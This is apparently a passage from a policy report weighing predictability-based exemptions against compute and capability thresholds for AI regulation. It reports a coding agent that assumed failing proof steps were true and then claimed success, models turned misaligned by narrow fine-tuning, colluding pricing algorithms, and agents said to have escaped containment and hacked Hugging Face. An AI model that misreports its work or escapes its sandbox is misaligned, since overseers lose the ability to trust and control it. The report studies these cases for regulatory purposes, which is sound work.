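A proof can also guarantee a minimum for a network's average accuracy. The simplest way is to run the network on every possible input and count the correct answers, but this soon becomes impractical. If a network has to pick the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are about 17 million possible inputs. With ten numbers, there are about 10^18.

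Researchers can shorten the proof if they understand how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the network's parameters and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. For example, one part of the network might find the largest number while another copies it to the output. The program could put a bound on each part's errors separately instead of trying every combination of numbers.

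*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers trained to pick the largest number. A fuller explanation of how a model worked allowed a shorter proof, and a more faithful explanation gave a higher guaranteed accuracy. The main obstacle was the many small errors that followed no pattern. Because the explanation did not account for them, the proof had to assume they combined in the worst possible way, which lowered the guaranteed accuracy.

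Later work extended the method to modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, and to related mathematical tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these proofs gave meaningful guarantees, but that people still have to write them by hand, which is the main barrier to using the method on larger models.

An accuracy guarantee is stronger than a sampling result, which can overstate a network's accuracy by chance. But the guarantee doesn't identify the inputs on which the network fails, and it requires an exact description of the mix of inputs, which is easy to give for lists of numbers but not for a shop's customers.

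Proofs about a model's internal workings are further from what a regulator needs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about which parts of an input a transformer attends to when the input changes slightly. Such a statement can be true even if the model's answer is wrong.

### Solvers, proofs and networks written by AI

AI can now do much of the work that made verification slow and expensive. Vibecheck, created over two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and lost no points for wrong results.

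AI agents have also written proofs about trained networks. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) cites a Lean proof, written and reviewed by agents, that a network correctly adds numbers of any length. Earlier computer-assisted proofs about a trained transformer had covered only inputs of a fixed size. The training method mattered. The proof covers a network trained with feedback on the carried digit at every step of an addition, but a version that got feedback only after the last step remained unproven.

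Machine checking is essential here because an agent may look for a way around the proof. Philipp cites a coding agent that assumed failing steps were true, then reported success. Philipp's system lists every remaining assumption and stops agents from editing the specification. People still have to review the specification, because the system can also stop agents from editing a wrong one.

Another approach is to have an AI write a network that is easy to prove correct. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 small networks whose parameters a language model had set from plain-language instructions, without training. It proved that 12 of them give exactly the right output for every input in a stated set, one of them after a single number was corrected. Each proof took about a minute or less. One network checks the final digit of a 16-digit card number. Its proof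 covers all 10^16 possible numbers in a tenth of a second, because it follows 145 possible intermediate states instead of trying each number.

These proofs also show that 32-bit arithmetic introduces no rounding error, whatever the order of addition, if every sum inside the network stays small enough. The guarantee fails under certain common settings that use less precise arithmetic to save time. A network can also be wrong without warning outside its domain. The one that finds shortest routes is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and reports 4,096 for anything longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler than a network for a rule that stands alone.

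### When size matters again

A rule that accepted only proofs would in practice exempt mostly small networks, even if it never mentioned size. Larger networks usually have more units to split and looser bounds, as the wider image classifiers did. But the difficulty of a proof also depends on the operations a network uses. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for VGG-16 but left more than a third unsettled for vision transformers with about a two-thousandth as many parameters, which contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU units. The set of inputs matters too. On one ACAS Xu network, widening it lengthened the proof from six seconds to four hours.

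A drafter therefore does not need to add a size limit to a proof requirement. The clause could instead specify the inputs, the property to be proved, the exact version of the network and the arithmetic it runs on, and require an independent check of the result. As solvers improve, more networks could then qualify for the exemption without a change in the law.

The collision network suits this kind of clause because its properties are simple statements about five numbers. Aviation regulators can also use proof to get evidence about untested inputs, which tracing a network's parameters to requirements can't provide. They would still need separate evidence about pilots, sensors and the movement of the aircraft.

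For the sepsis alarm, engineers could prove that a worse result on a particular blood test never lowers a patient's risk category. In a logistic regression, checking the sign of one weight can be enough to prove this. No proof about the network can show that the alarm catches 90% of sepsis cases, because that also depends on the patients.

The chatbot has about seven times as many parameters as VGG-16 and writes text one token at a time, so a proof about everything it might say is infeasible. But if ordinary code blocks everything except the 200 approved replies, engineers can prove that customers will never see any other reply by verifying only that code, however large the model is. They could prove that refunds never exceed a cap in the same way. Neither proof would show that the chatbot picks the right reply or refunds the right customer.

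## Checking small models for unexpected behaviour

A test or a proof covers only behaviour that someone thought to check. An exemption for small models relies partly on the assumption that they can do little else. That assumption has failed for language models with a few billion parameters, a digit-recognition model with 270,000 parameters, and pricing algorithms that amount to a table of numbers. In most of these cases, though, someone had retrained the model, moved it to a new setting or run it alongside other systems.

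### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues (2025) found the best-known example, called emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how models trained this way praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

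Emergent misalignment also occurs in much smaller models. Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in models with about half a billion parameters, and published sets of harmful medical, financial and extreme sports advice. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with three billion parameters on each set and asked it 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were coherent but misaligned, depending on the set.

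In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. They scored each increase in misbehaviour as a fraction of the largest increase possible. For example, if misbehaviour rises from 20% to 60% of answers, the score is 0.5, because it rose by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80.

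| Model | Parameters | Average score (0 is no change) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The smallest model changed more than any of the three models with around 30 billion parameters. Some of the scores have other possible explanations. Ministral lost 6.7 points on ordinary ability tests, so part of its score may reflect mistakes. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, which may have affected its score.

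In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) got results that favour small models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 235 billion misbehaved with both random seeds. Three others misbehaved with one seed, and the remaining seven, which had between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters, misbehaved with neither.

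The choice of training data may explain part of the disagreement. Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers to the original study's eight questions, while some other data sets produced many. But Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger link with size after training on medical data, so the effect of size is still unsettled. A regulator who trained a small model only on insecure code could wrongly conclude that training can't make it misaligned.

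A developer could have predicted part of the pattern. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took models of 14 billion to 32 billion parameters and measured, before fine-tuning, how far each test question lay from the training data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores. These measurements don't show whether the training answers are harmful, so they are more useful for choosing test questions than for deciding whether a data set is safe. Reading the data may not be enough either, because *Persona Features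 Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

The reported rates depend heavily on who or what scores the answers. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs, and the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless but odd material, after which about 5% of its answers were misaligned. Any unusual training may therefore produce a rate of a few per cent. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model, and about 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse it. Most of this rapid reversal disappeared when they made the good and bad answers equally long.

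Ordinary precautions during training also help. When *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed harmful advice with an equal amount of normal chat, only one of six fine-tuned models with eight or nine billion parameters was clearly affected, at 18%. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven affected training runs, the model had learned at least 90% of its coding task before it began to misbehave, so stopping early would have avoided the problem.

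A routine update could affect the shop's chatbot. The developer might fine-tune it on past staff replies, many of which give wrong advice about returns. Testing it afterwards only on returns would miss any change in how it answers a question about cleaning fluid. A single overall score could also hide the change. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the scores for at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20.

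### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model can pick up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a "teacher" model, told to be obsessed with cats, continued sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. Researchers have found this effect, called subliminal learning, in GPT-4o and in open models with four and seven billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein note that misalignment can also spread this way.

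Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a simple network that reads handwritten digits. The version in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) has two hidden layers of 256 units, or about 270,000 parameters. It has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The experiment has three steps:

1. Make two identical networks, a teacher and a student.
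2. Train the teacher to recognise digits, using only its ten digit outputs.
3. Train the student to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

The student is trained without any digits or labels, yet *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that it classifies more than 50% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that the digit outputs and the spare outputs, though separate, depend on the same earlier layers, which the teacher's training has changed.

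A toy network shows how an identical start lets the student acquire the teacher's skill. Its one adjustable parameter, w, determines a main output of 2w and a spare output of 3w. Both networks start with w = 1. Training on the main task moves the teacher to w = 1.5, which raises its spare output from 3 to 4.5. A student trained to give 4.5 as its spare output must also move to w = 1.5, so its main output becomes 3, like the teacher's. If the student's spare output had been −3w, the same training would have moved it to w = −1.5, and its main output would have been −3.

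Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for a teacher and student with the same starting parameters. In outline, let d be a small change in the teacher's parameters, and let J be the matrix that converts a small parameter change into a change in outputs. The teacher's outputs change by Jd. One small training step towards those outputs changes the student's parameters in proportion to JᵀJd. The overlap between the two changes is:

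d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever inputs the student trains on. The argument fails if the two networks start with different parameters, because their matrices then differ.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences can pass between models that don't share a start, which the theorem doesn't rule out. They worked mainly with models of 160 million to one billion parameters and counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference for a chosen animal than any untreated student. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students met this standard, and the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points among them. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed,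 19% met it, and the typical rise was 0.8 points, although the largest was 61. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's word probabilities instead of its text, with preferences passing between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

Deleting every mention of the animal from the training data is therefore not enough, but other checks might have given a warning. In the 160-million-parameter models, artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. Comparing those frequencies with an ordinary model's would have shown that something was different, though not what. In the one-billion-parameter models, such sequences passed on only 5% to 36%, so a record of which model produced the training data would be a more dependable warning.

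Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters, but Tang and colleagues produced it without LoRA in a 160-million-parameter model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle. Tang and colleagues' strongest transfers between different 160-million-parameter models also often came after training so long that it damaged the student model's general command of language.

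### Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play simple video games from screen pixels. In CoinRun, a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the team moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half.

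Later work reproduced the CoinRun result. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may therefore have reached most of its coins by accident, yet both agents would have passed a test with a pass mark of 55%.

Someone who examined the training levels could have predicted the failure, because going right and getting the coin always earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

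### Pricing algorithms that kept prices high

Pricing algorithms can be simple enough to read in full and still produce a surprising market. Most of the research uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the profit it expects from each price in each situation. If two sellers each have 15 possible prices and remember only the previous round, each table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 numbers. After every round, the algorithm updates one of them:

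new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + γ × best next value)

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns and γ sets how much future profit counts. The best next value is the highest number in the table for the situation the algorithm has just reached.

Calvano and colleagues (2020) let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) explains that the algorithms learned to lower their prices when a rival did, then slowly raise them again. Nobody had programmed this response, but the threat of it can make undercutting unprofitable.

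For example, suppose two shops buy an item for £2, and 100 customers a round buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge £6, each makes a profit of £200 a round. A shop that cuts its price to £5 takes every customer and makes £300. If its rival then also charges £5 for three rounds, each shop makes £150 a round. Over the four rounds, the shop that cut its price makes £750, but it would have made £800 if both had stayed at £6.

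A pricing algorithm can still punish a rival's price cuts after it has stopped learning. The one tested in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) did so, using a strategy it had developed earlier against other algorithms. If an algorithm's responses are fixed in a table, anyone could look up its response to every situation, but they couldn't forecast the market price from that table alone, because the price also depends on what the rival does.

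High prices can also arise without threats. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, high prices persist among Q-learning sellers that eventually stop experimenting, and gives a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge. These sellers never learn that undercutting would be more profitable. Some economists call this "spurious" collusion and use "genuine" only for collusion that relies on punishment, but customers overpay in both cases.

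Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. It also cites a study in which collusion broke down when the trained algorithms moved from their training environment to a market. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they tried enough random prices. There is good evidence that simple algorithms can keep prices high, but only weak evidence about how common this is.

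Tests against a rival with fixed prices could easily have missed the behaviour. A better test is to run the algorithm against a copy of itself, force one copy to cut its price and record how the other responds. The collision network needs a similar test if other drones use it too. Simulations in which the other aircraft flies straight ahead don't show what happens when both aircraft turn as the network advises.

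### Small models that match much larger ones

Small models can also be more capable than their size suggests. In Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe tests, the distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters slightly outscored a Llama model with 29 times as many, but its successes were harder to predict. A rule that exempted models with few parameters would have exempted the Qwen model, even though it was the less predictable of the two.

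The Qwen model's teacher, DeepSeek's much larger R1, would have been a better clue than the model's own size. New York's law, as signed, took the teacher into account by covering models distilled from very large ones.

Longer working can also make a reasoning model more capable, and a developer can allow more of it after the tests without changing the model's parameters. A model tested with a limit of 1,000 tokens of working may solve problems it failed in the tests if the developer later raises the limit to 30,000. Its errors may also become more erratic, as Hägele and colleagues found for longer attempts. The certified domain should therefore include a limit on the length of the working.

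### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic is a typical example. If abilities appear this way, tests of a small model reveal little about its slightly larger successor.

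Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that sudden jumps in ability can come from the metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the model's underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit answer and has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. It will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time if that chance is 50%, 11% if it is 80%, and 60% if it is 95%. A test that marks only whole answers would show almost no ability and then a sharp rise, even though the model improved steadily.

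The choice of metric does not explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic where jumps remain under other metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds that a smooth metric can improve even when a model has learned nothing useful. On questions with four options, a model that always gives the first option 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, summed over the options, if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that gives each option 25% gets a better score, 0.75, although neither model can tell which answer is right.

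An applicant should report both partial-credit and whole-answer scores. Partial credit can show that a model is close to gaining an ability, but the failure limit should usually apply to whole answers, because a payment with one wrong digit in the account number can go to the wrong person.

### What a frozen model in a closed task avoids

Subliminal learning requires training, so a frozen model cannot acquire traits this way after it has been tested. Freezing gives less protection against emergent misalignment, because examples in a prompt can produce it without training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which such examples, on medical and security subjects, led to misalignment rates of 2% to 17%. A model may also have acquired unwanted traits or become misaligned before its developer froze it, through careless fine-tuning or training on another model's data.

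If a closed task accepts only a few set measurements, the input has no room for examples. A closed task also limits the damage that unexpected behaviour can do. The CoinRun agent did well as long as the coin stayed where it had been in training, and the sepsis alarm can only choose one of four risk categories.

The collision network is the least exposed of the three candidates. Its developers can train it directly on the original table, without text from another model, and then freeze it. A larger network could have the same protections, since they come from how people build and use the network. The chatbot has few of these protections. Customers can type anything into it, and at one billion parameters it is no smaller than models that have shown emergent misalignment or subliminal learning.

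### A checklist for applicants

1. Name the model that the applicant started from and every source of training data, including any text or probabilities produced by another model.
2. After each fine-tune, compare the new version with the old one on subjects outside the training data. Score each kind of misbehaviour separately, use more than one judge, and include a control trained on correct answers to the same questions.
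3. Look for anything that always accompanied the right answer or the reward in training, then test cases where the two come apart.
4. Compare the results with a baseline that ignores the goal, such as an agent that only runs to the right.
5. Run the model against copies of itself and against the other systems it will meet. Force one of them to behave differently and record how the others respond.
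6. Test the model with the longest working, the most helpful prompts and all the tools that users will have.
7. Report partial-credit and whole-answer scores for each task, and for earlier or smaller versions of the model where they exist.

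## Comparing predictability with compute and capability thresholds

A compute threshold takes almost no effort to apply, and a capability threshold directly targets dangerous abilities. A predictability exemption is worth writing only if it gives regulators something these two don't.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for compute thresholds by linking training compute to risk. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage, both because people can misuse them and because people rely on them more. Researchers have measured the link between compute and loss closely, but the links from loss to capability and from capability to harm are looser, so Heim and Koessler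 call compute an imperfect proxy for risk.

They still prefer compute as a starting point, for the same practical reasons that lawmakers chose it. For example, a cloud company can confirm how much compute was used without seeing the model. They calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 1,000 such chips a year, which is hard to hide and more than most small firms can afford.

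In Heim and Koessler's scheme, crossing the compute threshold should lead to notification and closer study, and the results should decide which safeguards the developer needs. A regulator could also require precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided it can remove them later if they prove unnecessary. A predictability exemption would be one way to remove them. Heim and Koessler also suggest raising the threshold if better understanding shows that the models above it pose little risk. But that would release every model between the old and new thresholds, whereas an exemption would release only the model that was studied.

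### Where compute falls short

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. Newer small models often outperform older large ones. For example, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, released about seven months earlier. Based on the number of tokens each was trained on, Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's compute.

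Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds, which is to act as a first filter. It is acceptable for this filter to catch some harmless models, because the next stage exempts them. This is a good answer for those models, but it doesn't address models the filter wrongly misses, because they never reach the next stage.

Developers can also get more capability from the same training compute. One way is model expansion, which uses a small trained network as the starting point for a larger one. In *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), Du and colleagues built a seven-billion-parameter model this way. It reached the same loss as an ordinary model with about a third fewer tokens, 194 billion instead of 300 billion. The same proportional reduction would take a training run from 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to about 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold.

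Improvements made after pre-training can matter more. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26. Some of the gain comes from inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. This doesn't count as training compute, so a developer can let a model reason for longer without bringing it closer to the threshold.

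Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14%. That advice is now outdated because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs.

The strongest recent evidence against a high compute threshold is Kaplan's December 2026 statement that most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. A forum post, backslashN's Shortform (2026), reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so leaving out that training does not explain the low totals. A commenter there points out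 that, under the statement's wording, the largest Claude models may have used more.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore missed some of the models it was meant to catch. A threshold of 10^25 may still work, because Kaplan did not give a figure for each model. He calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His disclosure supports lowering the threshold more than removing it, but the threshold will need to keep falling. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 10^25 in two years.

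### How a capability test triggers duties

A capability threshold starts with a written description of something a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The process then runs roughly as follows:

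1. The developer names the capability in advance and decides what test result would count as having it.
2. Evaluators give the model cheap tests first, such as questions that an expert in the field could answer.
3. If the model does well, they run a more realistic trial. Novices attempt a harmless simulation of the main steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare their success rates.
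4. If the result crosses the threshold, the developer must add safeguards before training further or releasing the model.

Trials with people are slow, and their results are often imprecise. Suppose four of 40 novices succeed without the model, and 12 of another 40 succeed with it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points to 37. If the threshold is a rise of 15 points, the trial has not shown whether the model exceeds it.

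A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that fails a dangerous task might succeed with a better prompt or another tool. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many safety plans of this kind depend on capability evaluations. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy argues that these evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect.

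California's SB 53 uses capability thresholds as well as a compute threshold. A State Assembly committee added amendments to the bill on publishing capability thresholds, disclosing when a model exceeds one and documenting the response. The enacted law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Each developer sets its own thresholds, which makes the rule flexible but lets two companies treat the same capability differently.

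Capability and predictability tests can't replace each other, because a capability test measures what a model can do at its best, while a predictability test concerns what it will do in ordinary use. A model that can't help with a weapon, for example, could still give customers erratic advice about cleaning fluid.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that lies between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training:

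loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the chief scientist's proposal, companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president,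 Greg Brockman, later called more broadly for limits on superintelligence, as Constantin describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the perplexity stays the same. A perplexity limit would therefore not have missed the efficient Claude models because they took less compute to train, as a compute limit did.

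Its main fault is that it covers only pre-training. In Kaplan's own figures, reported by The Rupture Brief, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference in scores came from later training. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

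Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He also points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so the results can't be compared.

Even on the same text, a model's loss per token depends on how long its tokens are. A model with a loss of 0.5 per token, on tokens averaging four characters, has a loss of 0.125 per character. Another model that predicts the text equally well, but splits it into tokens averaging five characters, has a loss of 0.625 per token and looks worse. A regulator could correct for this by measuring every model's loss per character on the same secret text, but it would have to keep that text out of every company's training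 data.

A more basic difficulty for an exemption is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so a regulator could know a model's perplexity precisely and still be surprised by what the model does. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had forecast which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### The same questions for each criterion

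| | Training compute | Capability tests | Predictability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the firm get an answer? | Before training, as an estimate | After training | After training, once someone has written the certified domain |
| What does it cost? | Almost nothing | Weeks of expert work for a realistic trial | From minutes of computing to years of collecting cases |
| Who can check it? | A cloud company or an auditor with the bills | Specialists with deep access to the model | Anyone with new test cases and a reliable answer key |
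| How closely does it track harm? | Loosely | Closely, for the dangers that someone thought to test | Closely for ordinary failures, poorly for misuse |
| What makes it go out of date? | Better algorithms | Better prompts and tools | Changes to the model, its users or its surroundings |
| How certain is the firm of its position? | Very, except close to the line | Little until the tests are finished | Little if the model's failure rate is close to the limit |

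Certainty is the hardest of these for a predictability test to provide. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000, a model that fails half that often has only a 10% chance of passing all 4,603 tests, so the regulator would probably refuse it even though it meets the standard.

A compute threshold doesn't give developers perfect certainty either. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and added 14% in fine-tuning would finish at 1.03 × 10^25, just over the EU's threshold. But it could have predicted this and shortened the fine-tuning, whereas no comparable adjustment guarantees that a model will pass a test of its behaviour.

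The three criteria also go out of date in different ways. A compute threshold stays in place until a legislature or agency changes it, which can be slow. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a state department must review SB 53's definitions every year, but sends its recommendations to the legislature. A predictability certificate can go out of date when the hospital using the sepsis alarm buys a new blood analyser, even if neither the law nor the model has changed. Somebody has to notice such changes, so predictability is the most demanding of the three criteria to maintain.

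### The burden on small firms

Heim and Koessler argue that a first filter must be easy to measure early, which at present rules out capability evaluations. They also value compute because it rises with cost, so the duties fall mostly on firms that can afford them. If a law required every developer to test its model to find out whether the law applied, the smallest firms would pay the most relative to their income.

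The argument also applies to predictability tests, because their cost depends on the limit and hardly at all on the size of the firm. Grading the 4,603 conversations for the shop's chatbot takes about 77 hours, which costs roughly £1,900 at £25 an hour. That is nearly 1% of annual sales for a shop that takes £200,000 a year, but about 0.001% for a retailer with annual sales of £200 million. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would make grading cost ten times as much for both.

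However, a firm takes an exemption test only if it wants the exemption. If the duties would cost the shop £20,000 and it has a 90% chance of passing, paying £1,900 for the test is sensible. If the duties would cost £1,500, it can comply instead. So the burden depends on whether the rule covers a firm by default. A small firm is usually exempt under a compute threshold without doing anything, but if the rule covers everyone except those who prove their models predictable, it has to pay for either the test or the duties.

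California may move towards the second arrangement. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends state standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If applied literally, these standards would cover the shop's supplier. The state has also passed laws setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. These bodies could make predictability tests cheaper by sharing test sets and reusing one supplier's results for many customers, as long as the customers stay within the same certified domain.

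### Regulating the company

Rules can also apply to companies instead of models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A developer would have duties based on a characteristic of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research, and those duties would cover its conduct as a whole. This deals with risks that arise before any product exists, such as the theft of a model or its unsupervised use inside the company. It also avoids arguments over whether a retrained version counts as a new model.

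SB 53 already combines a revenue threshold with a compute threshold. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing the law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. A new bill relies even more on the identity of the firm. It would cover the five fastest-moving AI companies and limit the share of their computing power they devote to self-improving AI, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

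A law can cover the right company without imposing duties that suit the risk. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

Regulation by company suits the developers of the most advanced models, who are few and rich. It works poorly for small firms with dangerous specialised tools, and it can burden large firms' harmless ones. It is also a poor substitute for evidence about behaviour. The FDA's experience with radiology software showed that regulators can infer little about a company's next product from its earlier approval.

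### Five models under three criteria

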